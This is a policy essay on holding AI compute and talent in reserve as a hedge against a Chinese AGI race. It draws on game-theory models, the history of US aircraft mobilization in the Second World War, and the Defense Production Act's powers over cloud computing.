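# Surge Capacity and Mobilization Planning as a Hedge in AI Competition

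## What it means to hold AI capacity in reserve

Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly above the current rate, using plant, contracts or stocks arranged beforehand. Armies have long kept it for ammunition and missiles. It also matters in the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence, where neither government can be certain how hard the other is trying to build the most advanced systems. Each can start a crash program, an all-out effort to build those systems as soon as possible, whatever the cost. Or it can continue at an ordinary pace, hold the means to speed up, and use them only if its rival starts a crash program. The second option is a hedge, because the government pays for reserve capacity now to limit its loss if its rival turns out to be racing.

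Most of the vocabulary comes from military planning, where writers have used it loosely. *Industrial Strength Defense* (Libicki, 1990), a study of missile production for the US National Defense University, used "surge" for the first rise in output, to between 50 and 200 percent above the peacetime rate, and "mobilization" for the later conversion of the commercial economy to war production. The official doctrine in *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010) counts surging the industrial base as part of mobilization. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) separates the two again, defining a surge as a temporary increase that leaves the civilian economy alone. Loidolt's distinction is more useful for AI, since a government could speed up a few companies without mobilizing, that is, without directing an economy's plant, materials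 and people to a security purpose.

### Why doubt about a rival favors a hedge

Much of the argument for racing immediately assumes that China is already racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argues that this call rested on thin evidence.

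The evidence on whether China is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mixed. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) gives an unqualified answer in its title. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines, though it names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk of AGI. Chan, testifying to a House committee in 2026, attributed the pattern partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to Chinese firms' limited access to capital and large-scale computing. Those limits could ease. The most recent assessment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not yet guide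 the field and may never do so. This evidence would not reveal a program that Beijing chose to hide.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a reward of A and the other a reward of B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of accidents, misuse or war. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B).

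If that reward exceeds c, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but only while each country believes the other is holding back. In every version of the game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too.

Comparing the reward with c is enough when both countries choose only once, at the same moment. Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which they choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country can then keep to the baseline, watch its rival, and accelerate for good if the rival does, and the threat of that response can keep both at the baseline. This is close to a hedge, but a country in the model can accelerate in the next round without having paid beforehand for the means to do so. Adding a reserve to the single-choice game takes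 three more quantities: q, the probability that the rival accelerates; h, the hedger's chance of being first against an accelerating rival, somewhere between x and one half; and k, the cost of the reserve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A − B = 100, x = 0.3, c = 50, h = 0.4 and k = 2. Racing now gains 20 − 50(1 − q) compared with staying at the baseline and preparing nothing, because it always improves the racer's odds but brings on the shared danger when the rival would have held back. Hedging gains 10q − 2 by the same comparison.

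| Probability that the rival races | Gain from racing now | Gain from hedging | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −25 | −1 | Stay at the baseline |
| 50% | −5 | +3 | Hedge |
| 90% | +15 | +7 | Race now |

With these numbers, the hedge is the best choice for any probability between 20 and 70 percent. Outside that range, another option is better. The result also depends heavily on h, because a reserve that takes too long to start gives the hedger odds barely better than those of a country that prepared nothing.

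The calculation treats q as fixed, but a rival may read the reserve as preparation for a race and start one. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, considers a law that would let Washington consolidate computing capacity to increase its lead over China. Such a law would strengthen the American fallback if talks failed, which might push Beijing toward a deal. It might also make racing more attractive to Washington and deepen mistrust on both sides. Marsh is uneasy about all measures of this kind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also oppose an all-out race, but would focus on making the AI industry resilient and countering AI-enabled weapons, so that leaders keep their options open whoever gets to AGI first.

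### What goes into AI capability

AI capability has six main ingredients: chips, data centers, electricity, skilled people, methods and data. Most of the chips are accelerators, processors specialized for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The processing capacity they provide is called compute. Data centers house and cool the chips and link them with fast networks, and the largest draw as much power as a city. Methods are the algorithms and know-how that produce a better model from the same amount of calculation. Data are the text, code, images and practice tasks that the model learns from.

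Companies use compute to train AI models and to run finished models for users (inference). In training, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Inference can be split among many separate sites. The same accelerators can usually do both, so a fleet that serves customers today is also a possible training reserve, though a less useful one if the links between its machines are slow. Marsh wants the United States to develop equipment that would restrict a data center to inference on approved models, as a way to verify a future agreement with China. Chips restricted this way could not be used in a training surge.

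A reserve's purpose determines how many of the six ingredients it needs. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators for government use (Lehane 2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in this request because it sells the models that would run on that supply. Lehane's list omits methods and data, which fits a reserve for running models that companies have already trained. His example is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was already in place when researchers there wanted to run OpenAI's o3 model. A government that wanted to match a rival's crash program would need all six ingredients.

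### Four forms of reserve

The simplest reserve is idle stock, such as accelerators in a warehouse or a finished but unused data center. Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the US government stores in case supply is cut. Unlike oil, which stays useful in storage, accelerators fall behind newer ones within a few years, and Lehane himself wants the government's compute to be "refreshable".

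Stock is also expensive. In the 1980s a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked contractors what they would need to surge production of twenty types of guided weapon at once. Libicki reports that the cost came to $1.4 billion, 90 percent of it for inventory bought in advance. For the Navy's weapons, each dollar spent beforehand allowed only $1.60 of extra missiles between six and 24 months after the surge began. Most of the firms assumed they had to stock every part that takes more than six months to arrive. But for a missile due a year into the surge, a firm needs to stock only the parts that take more than a year. Stocking this way would have halved the cost, but only one prime contractor in nine did so.

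A warm base is a production line that its owner keeps running at a low rate, or staffed and maintained, so that it can expand. Loidolt compared four missiles whose production the United States wanted to raise after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Army had kept buying the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defense system, and its production rate doubled. The production line for the Javelin anti-tank missile was barely active, and output rose by 14 percent in two years. The sample is small, and Loidolt concedes that the missiles were neither randomly chosen nor perfectly comparable, but the Javelin case suggests that a line can run at too low a rate to serve as a warm base. In AI, the equivalent would be a lab with a working team and training runs under way at a modest pace. Of the four forms, a warm base does most to preserve people and methods. To preserve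 only the people, Marsh suggests a cheaper option, a reserve corps of AI specialists under an existing provision of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and pay for new capacity.

Standby rights leave the capacity in commercial use and give the government a claim on it. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) recommends clauses in ordinary munitions contracts that let the buyer demand faster delivery. Similar rights are attractive for AI because companies already hold so much compute. OpenAI alone had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts by April 2026, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would let business customers reserve compute for up to three years,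 at a discount that grows with the commitment. Those customers expect to use what they reserve, so the price they pay is a poor guide to what a government would pay for a right it hopes never to use.

The last form is a prepared site, with land, permits, a power connection and perhaps a building, but no chips. Its owner avoids paying for hardware that becomes outdated while unused, and can install the newest accelerators when they are needed. But the owner then depends on suppliers to deliver the chips when other buyers may want them just as badly.

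### New output and reallocated output

A surge can add to a country's total capacity or move existing capacity from one user to another. Installing newly made accelerators at a prepared site adds to the total. When the government uses a standby right, it takes capacity from other customers, so the total stays the same. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* raises the same doubt about DPA spending, noting that few assessments track whether it has expanded the industrial base as a whole or merely filled gaps in it.

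Reallocating existing compute can still let a country match a rival. If that takes one very large training run, gathering scattered accelerators may be enough, even though the country has no more of them than before. Marsh's law on consolidating compute would work this way. The other labs and businesses that were using the machines would lose access to them for as long as the surge lasts.

Planners can also count the same capacity twice. When Raytheon studied a surge in production of its Sparrow missile in the 1980s, it had trouble finding out how fast parts could arrive, because its suppliers together supported more than a hundred other military programs, many with a higher priority. Planners who considered one weapon at a time assumed that each weapon would have those suppliers to itself. The same error would occur if a cloud company promised the same accelerators to two government departments.

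### Whether the reserve arrives in time

A hedge works only if the surge delivers before the rival's lead becomes intolerable. Counting in months from the day the rival starts its crash program, the condition is:

d + p + s ≤ R + L

- R is the time the rival's crash program needs to succeed.
- d is the time until the other government detects it.
- p is the time that government takes to decide.
- s is the time the surge then takes to match the rival's result.
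- L is the tolerable lag, the longest the government can afford to be behind.

The warning time is R − d, the interval between detecting the program and the date it would succeed. Deciding to surge and completing the surge must together take no longer than the warning time plus the tolerable lag.

In an illustrative case, with numbers that are not estimates, a rival's program takes 24 months and the government can tolerate finishing three months behind it, so the government has 27 months from the program's start. Detecting the program takes six months, deciding to surge takes three, and the surge takes 18, which uses all 27. If the surge takes 24 months instead, the total rises to 33 and the hedge fails by six months. An instant decision would recover only three of those months, and better intelligence could recover all six only if the government detected the program on its first day. The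 original case has no margin either, so a one-month error in the wrong direction on any of the five numbers would make the hedge fail.

Marsh thinks that US intelligence could find most of the world's AI compute, because data centers are large and run hot, and CNAS wants Washington to build a technically sophisticated system to track the inputs to AGI. Satellites would have less to find if a rival switched existing data centers from inference to training, because it would build nothing new. Loidolt recommends choosing tripwires in advance, meaning statements or actions by an adversary that would trigger the surge. Without them, officials may still be arguing about how urgent the matter is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left.

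The ingredients arrive in parallel, so the surge time, s, depends on the slowest one. If accelerators took nine months, staff six and a power connection 24, s would be at least 24 months, and stockpiling accelerators would not shorten it. Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, makes a similar point about nations, which need money, workers, industry and political will, any of which can become the bottleneck.

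Peacetime lead times, the delays between an order and usable output, can also overstate how long production must take. In the 1980s, researchers from the Center for Naval Analyses asked Honeywell how it could raise output of the Mk-46 torpedo from 80 a month to 800. According to Libicki, they found that the longest chain of operations on one torpedo took under a hundred hours of work but stretched over six months, because the factory moved torpedoes through in monthly batches, with 79 waiting while workers handled one. Much of that delay served to save money, and a government in a hurry could choose to accept higher costs to avoid it.

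The tolerable lag is the most disputed term. If the first country to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, L is zero, and the hedge in the example falls three months short even with the 18-month surge. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to apply it to particular tasks at a bearable cost, and that would give a follower more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a commentary, interprets China as planning on this basis and accepting models one to two years behind America's while its chip industry catches up.

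Past efforts to hold capacity ready provide real figures to compare with the guesses. The useful questions about each effort are what the government or company held ready, how many months passed between the decision and usable output, what the bottleneck was, and how much it cost to keep the capacity ready while nobody used it.

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile and another of Loidolt's four cases, shows how the answers fit together. The United States had full stocks of the missile and a production line that had stopped and restarted seven times for foreign customers. But it had bought no new Stingers for itself in 18 years, and so had paid little to maintain the line. After Congress provided money in May 2022, the Pentagon signed a $624 million contract within the month. The manufacturer then found that parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold and had to be redesigned,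 that most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired, and that rocket motors were in short supply. The Pentagon and the company estimated that the missiles would not arrive before mid-2026, about four years after the order.

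## American war production, 1938 to 1945

Some writers who want Washington to mobilize the AI industry take the Second World War as their model. American factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces wartime statistical tables. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 96,318 for 1944, and *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, gives more than 96,000. By any of these counts, output rose about sixteenfold in four years. By weight it rose 45-fold, because the planes of 1944 were also much larger.

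| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy bombers | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 2,731 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 318 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,615 | 17,632 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,524 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 15,173 | 7,578 |

The aircraft totals for 1940 and 1941 overstate early progress because nearly half of the aircraft built in those years were trainers. Heavy bombers, the hardest aircraft to build, became plentiful only in 1943.

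### The plan that Roosevelt shelved

American troops in the First World War fought largely with French and British munitions because mobilization at home had gone badly. In 1920 Congress told the Assistant Secretary of War to prepare for the next mobilization, and over the following two decades his officers wrote and rewrote an Industrial Mobilization Plan. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, a critical history of the effort, the plan would have put a single administrator in charge of the war economy on "M-Day", which the planners equated with a declaration of war. New laws would have controlled prices, wages, labor and trade. According to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 4*, a National Defense University text, the 1933 version ran to 102 pages plus draft bills, while the 1939 version had 18 pages.

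In August 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked a board of prominent businessmen and educators to review the plan. The board endorsed most of it, but Roosevelt disbanded the board in November. Organized labor and farm groups opposed the plan. Roosevelt doubted that Congress would pass the laws it required, and he did not want to give military officers control of the economy.

The prewar mobilization plan would have suited events poorly. The planners thought it inconceivable that the country would mobilize before it was at war, but rearmament began earlier and grew in stages. They made no allowance for arming allies. They also misjudged the need for materials, expecting an army of four million to need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years when the real figure was nearly a million.

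By Gropman's count, the officers had also surveyed about 30,000 firms by 1940 to find out what each could make. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, says the surveys helped the Air Corps little because the law required competitive bidding, which kept the Air Corps from simply sending orders to the factories it had picked. Congress allowed negotiated contracts in July 1940, but by then most of the factory assignments were meaningless. Gropman gives the surveys more credit, because over 90 percent of the Army's negotiated ordnance contracts went to surveyed firms. But the 30,000 firms probably included most of the companies able to do the work, and many of them would have won contracts without the surveys.

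### Orders before the war

Educational orders were the only part of prewar planning that put work into factories. These were small production contracts for weapons that a firm did not normally make, and they let the Army test whether the firm could learn to produce them. A contemporary newspaper report, transcribed in *War "Education" for Industry Near* (2009), gives the example of a clock manufacturer making metal parts for artillery range finders. The War Department had asked for such orders since 1927, and Congress authorized them in June 1938.

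Congress provided $34.5 million for educational orders over three fiscal years, less than 1 percent of what the country later invested in aircraft plants alone. The Air Corps received $14.5 million of it, mostly in 1941, when Ford, Chrysler and Hudson were already preparing for bomber work. Aircraft manufacturers had objected to teaching their trade to car companies, which they feared would become competitors, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940.

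France and Britain did much more to prepare American industry. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939 they ordered over 1,500 American planes, mostly trainers and obsolescent models. By September 1940 Britain, which had taken over the French contracts, planned to buy more than 14,000. The two governments also committed $123 million by February 1941 to extend factories and speed up production. They quadrupled American capacity to build aircraft engines, mostly before Washington's own enlarged program began in June 1940. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* estimates that their money brought forward the peak of American output by as much as a year.

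These orders gave the United States a warm base that its own taxpayers had largely not funded. But to accommodate the foreign orders, the Air Corps agreed in March 1940 to release its latest models for export and wait longer for its own planes. That summer, as British orders grew, the Air Corps was raising its requirement to 21,485 aircraft, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes officials struggling to divide the limited production between Britain and the Air Corps.

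Aircraft contracts lagged behind the money Congress voted for them. In June 1940 Congress lowered the limit on profits from these contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with factories they did not need. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The standoff ended in October, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off the cost of new factories over five years. Many companies and banks still would not risk financing new factories. The government usually built the factory itself and leased it to a company, and it provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

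### Willow Run

Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940. That autumn officials asked the car industry to help build bombers, and Ford took on the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Ford built a plant for it at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. According to *Chronology*, the timeline in a scholarly book that covers the plant, the Air Corps issued letters of intent on February 21, 1941, and Ford broke ground on April 18 and completed the first B-24 on September 10, 1942.

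Ford struggled for the next 18 months. It assembled 56 bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. By September 1943 the Army Air Forces' Materiel Command had so little confidence in Ford that it suggested the government take over the plant's management. The plant reached its full rate, about one bomber an hour, in March 1944. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a page from The Henry Ford museum, reports 453 aircraft in 468 working hours that April, whereas the official history gives a monthly peak of 428 in August.

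Ford took almost 19 months from the letters of intent to produce a bomber and about 37 to reach the full rate, or 17 and 35 months from the start of construction. The average new aircraft assembly plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane and 31 to reach full operation. Ford was a little quicker than average to the first plane and slower to mass production. A planner who took Ford's first delivery as the start of full production would have been a year and a half too early.

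Part of the delay arose because aircraft were more complex than cars, and The Henry Ford notes that their constant design changes suited a standardized assembly line poorly. Ford also had trouble housing its workers. In August 1942 state police evicted workers who had been camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions. Federal agencies had planned 6,000 permanent homes, then cut the number to 2,500 and switched to temporary housing. The first family apartments opened a year after the evictions. Employment peaked at 42,506 in June 1943 and had fallen to 28,411 a year later, while output rose. Some of that fall came from more efficient production, but Ford had also agreed to move part of the work to subcontractors.

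Other ways to increase output were faster than building a new assembly plant, but not by much. Companies needed an average of about 21 months to expand an existing plant and 23 to build a new engine plant. Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long as building a new one, because making the special machinery took as long as putting up the building. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, nineteen months after Roosevelt's call, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production in the first year of war relied on extensions to existing factories. The United States had time to build the new factories because Britain and the Soviet Union were doing the fighting.

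### Machine tools, metals and labor

The scarcest input changed during the expansion. In 1941 industrialists who surveyed the factories for the government reported that the worst shortage was of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. By mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus of these tools.

Metals were the next constraint. Officials had first given defense orders priority ratings, which moved an order up the queue but produced no extra metal. Gropman writes that every agency wanted its orders filled before everyone else's, and the ratings stopped being a useful guide to which orders to fill first. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. The board could compel any producer to accept war orders and could requisition property. That November it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced ratings for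 steel, copper and aluminum with fixed allocations.

The plan ran on a quarterly cycle. Each manufacturer listed the metal needed for one unit of its product and sent the list to its customer, and so on up to the main contractor for each weapon. The contractor added its suppliers' needs to its own and sent the total to the agency buying the weapon, such as the War Department. A War Production Board committee compared all the agencies' claims with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their suppliers.

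Suppose agencies wanted 130 tons of copper and mills could supply 100. Under ratings, 130 tons of orders would compete for the metal, and some factories would finish bodies for weapons whose other parts never came. Under allotment, the committee would cut programs to fit 100 tons before anyone placed an order. Because the committee added up the claims of every program, it also avoided the double counting that Raytheon later ran into with the Sparrow missile.

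Running the plan took many thousands of people, and it did not take full effect until the third quarter of 1943. Aircraft production in 1942 was already eight times that of 1940, so allotment can explain the later growth better than the first surge.

By Gropman's account, labor was a bottleneck throughout the war. Nelson let the agency that managed manpower stay independent of his board, so separate bodies allocated metal and workers. Experienced managers were scarce too. The five leading aircraft companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time companies needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

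### How much was planning, and how much was slack

The American economy had a great deal of unused capacity when Roosevelt mobilized it. Five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, after a year and a half of rearmament. *$u^* = \sqrt{uv}$* (2022), an economics paper on unemployment, credits the war with ending the Depression's labor market slack, through huge government spending and interest rates that the Federal Reserve held low at the Treasury's request. Consumer spending rose during the war, which would have been hard if every new arms worker had come from a civilian job.

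*The Production Record* considers new production techniques the most important factor in the growth of aircraft output, but its own figures suggest that labor mattered more. Output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, while the workforce, including subcontractors, grew perhaps 16-fold. Output per worker therefore rose only about 2.8-fold, close to the 2.6-fold rise in a separate official measure from July 1941 to July 1944. The effects of labor and technique are hard to separate, though, because assembly lines made it possible to employ so many people without aircraft experience.

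Idle factories mattered less to war production than idle workers did. Most of the increase in aircraft came from plants and extensions built after 1939. In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers argued that half the car industry's capacity was unused and could produce 500 fighters a day without reducing car output. The companies replied that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools were suitable. They were far too pessimistic, since about 66 percent were doing war work by June 1942. But the government had stopped car production by then, so this does not show that the industry could have built the fighters without reducing car output.

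Historians agree more about the weakness of the interwar plan than about what followed. Gropman finds the plan superficial, though he argues that Roosevelt ended up with something close to its essential structure in 1943, after years of wasted effort. *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning*, an Army War College article that draws lessons from the interwar period, rates the later plans more highly, crediting them with "sophistication and detail". *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives most of the credit for wartime output to the factories that the government and its allies financed in 1940 and 1941. Gropman argues that this output was not a miracle, because the country had abundant raw materials, skilled labor and two oceans that kept enemy bombers away, and he thinks it could have been higher.

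Gropman also describes other historians' criticisms. Paul Koistinen argues that Nelson failed to control either the industrialists on his staff or the armed services. Harold Vatter objects that locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Alan Milward describes new factories that could never have obtained the raw materials they needed. The aircraft program also had waste, such as the Higgins plant in New Orleans, which cost over $23 million and built two transport planes before the war ended. By the end of 1943 the country clearly had more munitions capacity than it needed.

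The strongest case for planning rests on the early orders and new factories, which saved time, whereas the written plan saved very little. None of these would have produced 95,000 aircraft a year without millions of available workers.

### The arsenal analogy

Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal, applies this history to AI. Pham describes the wartime system as a "ruthlessly efficient" partnership in which private firms kept ownership and control, and proposes a National AGI Consortium modeled partly on the War Production Board. The industry-led consortium would coordinate power, permits and shared compute, and would fund research that no single firm would pay for, but it would not build AGI itself.

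Private operation of the factories is a fair comparison, since Ford ran Willow Run and companies would presumably run the data centers in an AI mobilization. The comparison is weaker on ownership, because by the end of 1944 the government owned about 55 percent of the facilities making Army Air Forces equipment. Pham's description of the mobilization as "efficient" is also doubtful. Pham cites Gropman, but in a different work on the same mobilization, Gropman counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor. The system also relied on compulsion as well as partnership, since the War Production Board ordered an end to car production. Congress kept some of this power after the war, and Schadlow notes that President Truman presented the Defense Production Act of 1950 as a continuation of the wartime War Powers Acts.

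The role of government demand in war production carries over only partly to AI. In 1940 aircraft companies would not build on the scale required until a government paid. AI companies are already building for private customers, and Pham's figures include OpenAI's plan to spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029. Those customers are financing capacity that the government may want later, as French and British orders did before the war, but they also want to keep using it.

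The car makers faced the same conflict. In 1940 and 1941 they had their best business since 1929. Officials concluded that no car company would convert its own plants unless all its competitors did, because a company that converted alone would lose its place in the market. The government built them new factories instead. The problem ended when the government ordered every company to stop making cars. A lab that handed its accelerators to a national program while its rivals kept theirs would take the same risk.

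The comparison with AI is weakest on idle resources. Pham reports that data centers in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection and that 75 percent of AI companies are short of talent. An AI surge would therefore begin more like the mobilization of 1942 than that of 1940, by taking capacity from other users. The US government was slow to take that step. In August 1941 it agreed with car makers to cut passenger-car output by 43 percent for the year, mainly to save scarce materials, but it halted production and converted the plants in earnest only after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

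Aircraft designs were less settled than the analogy suggests. The Air Corps hoped to build a few proven models without changes, but planes in combat kept needing more armor, guns, range and electronic equipment. It therefore let factories produce standard planes and altered them afterward in modification centers, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Still, Ford was copying a bomber that already flew. A government that wanted more capacity to run existing AI models would be in much the same position and could work out how many machines it needed. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would be ordering something nobody had yet designed, so it could not know how much plant or time the work would take.

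## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's 2026 threat to Anthropic

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. The original act let the president requisition property and control prices and wages, much as Roosevelt's government had done in World War II. Congress ended those powers in 1953, so the president can no longer use the act to seize property such as a data center. Title I lets the president put some orders ahead of others and decide who receives scarce goods, which in a surge can only move existing output from one buyer to another. Title III lets the president pay for new production capacity, which can add to total output. Title VII covers, among other things, demands for information and agreements between competing companies.

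A president can use these powers in peacetime. Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A "critical technology" is any technology the president designates as essential to national defense.

### One order for cloud computing

A rated order is a contract that a US supplier must accept and fill ahead of unrated ones. Under Commerce Department regulations, rated orders have two ranks. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, go ahead of both DO and unrated orders. Agencies regularly use ratings to buy software and IT services as well as weapons, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

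Suppose the Pentagon needs 20,000 accelerators for three months to run an AI model in a crisis. A cloud company has 100,000, and its customers have booked 90,000 of them. A contracting officer on a program that the Pentagon allows to use ratings writes a DO rating and a delivery date into the order. By default, Rozenshtein explains, the company may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or an order for something it does not supply. Neither ground applies here if the Pentagon pays the usual rate, because the company already rents out accelerators.

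The company fills half the order from its 10,000 free accelerators and takes the other 10,000 from customers with unrated bookings. If it had 20,000 free, no customer would lose any, because a rating matters only when a supplier cannot meet all its delivery dates. The DO order cannot displace a DO order the company accepted earlier for another military program, but a DX order could. If the company has to buy networking equipment for the work, it passes the rating to its supplier, whose other customers may then also have to wait.

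The Pentagon pays the contract price, and the company may not charge more than it does for comparable orders. The customers who lost their bookings bear the losses from the delay. They cannot recover damages from the cloud company, because Congress shielded suppliers from liability for the results of obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year's imprisonment for the person responsible, or both. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the government can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

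Rated orders need less preparation than any other part of the law because agencies use them all the time. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, reports over 2.5 million of them from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods and services. The figure is rough because defense officials estimated their share from the number of main contracts they had awarded. Suppliers did not always understand that they had to pass the rating on to their own suppliers, which could slow a surge that depended on parts from several tiers of companies.

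Routine use also makes a DO rating less valuable. If most defense contracts carry the rating, it moves an AI order ahead of commercial orders but not ahead of other defense orders. Officials had the same problem with priority ratings early in the Second World War. The congressional commission that called for a crash program in 2024 also proposed a DX rating for AI, which would put AI orders ahead of DO-rated military orders.

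### Allocation of scarce goods

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding how much each user receives. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

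An allocation order could reach further than a rated order. Officials might order every large cloud company to set aside a fifth of its capacity, instead of buying 20,000 accelerators from one company. The act seems broad enough to allow this because it mentions services and facilities, but the power is largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments have barely used allocation since the Korean War. Russell counted one allocation order in seven years, for scarce medical supplies during the pandemic.

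Congress excluded contracts of employment from Title I's priority power. The government can use a rated order to get priority access to a lab's machines, but not to make a researcher take or keep a job. The act does provide for an executive reserve, made up of people whom the government trains in peacetime and employs in an emergency. Marsh's proposed reserve corps of AI specialists would rest on this provision. However, Congress wrote it for executive positions in government, so it is better suited to officials who would manage a surge than to engineers who would train models inside a company.

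### Paying for new capacity

The government can use Title III to make or guarantee loans, install its own equipment in private factories, and buy goods outright. Section 303 also lets it sign purchase commitments lasting up to ten years. For example, a manufacturer of data-center switches might refuse to double the size of its factory because it doubts that demand will last. The government could promise to buy up to $100 million of unsold switches a year for five years, and the manufacturer could borrow against that promise to build the extension.

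If private demand holds up, the government never has to buy a switch and the country still has the larger factory. But Congress counts a contingent liability of this kind as money already obligated from the Defense Production Act Fund, so even an unused commitment could tie up as much as $500 million that the government might otherwise have spent on another shortage.

Before signing, the president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective and practical way to get it. The government must notify Congress, and it needs an act of Congress to take actions totaling more than $50 million on any one shortage. The president can waive all these requirements in a declared national emergency, or by determining that the shortage would severely impair national defense.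 The switch contract would therefore need either an act of Congress or a waiver.

According to Russell, agencies made 222 investments and one loan under Title III in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, totaling $3.6 billion. That is about half a billion dollars a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone plans to spend. At that level of funding, Title III could relieve a shortage of one component but could not pay for a large reserve of accelerators.

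Russell's figures are also relevant to Schadlow's doubt about whether this spending expands the industrial base. Nearly two-thirds of the completed investments with known outcomes sustained existing capacity, and the rest expanded it or established a new domestic source. Keeping a factory open can be worthwhile because it preserves a warm base, but officials should not count it as growth.

### Information and cooperation

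The government needs to know what capacity exists before it can direct it. Section 705 of the act lets the president subpoena records, inspect property and take sworn testimony, either to enforce the act or to study whether industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. The Commerce Department uses this power to study particular industries, including microelectronics.

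President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in a 2023 executive order that required companies to report on their training activities, their models' weights (the numerical settings that training produces), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those reports would have given officials part of the inventory that a surge needs, but the order gave the government no claim on the companies' computers. Republicans nevertheless criticized the demands as overreach, and President Trump later revoked the order.

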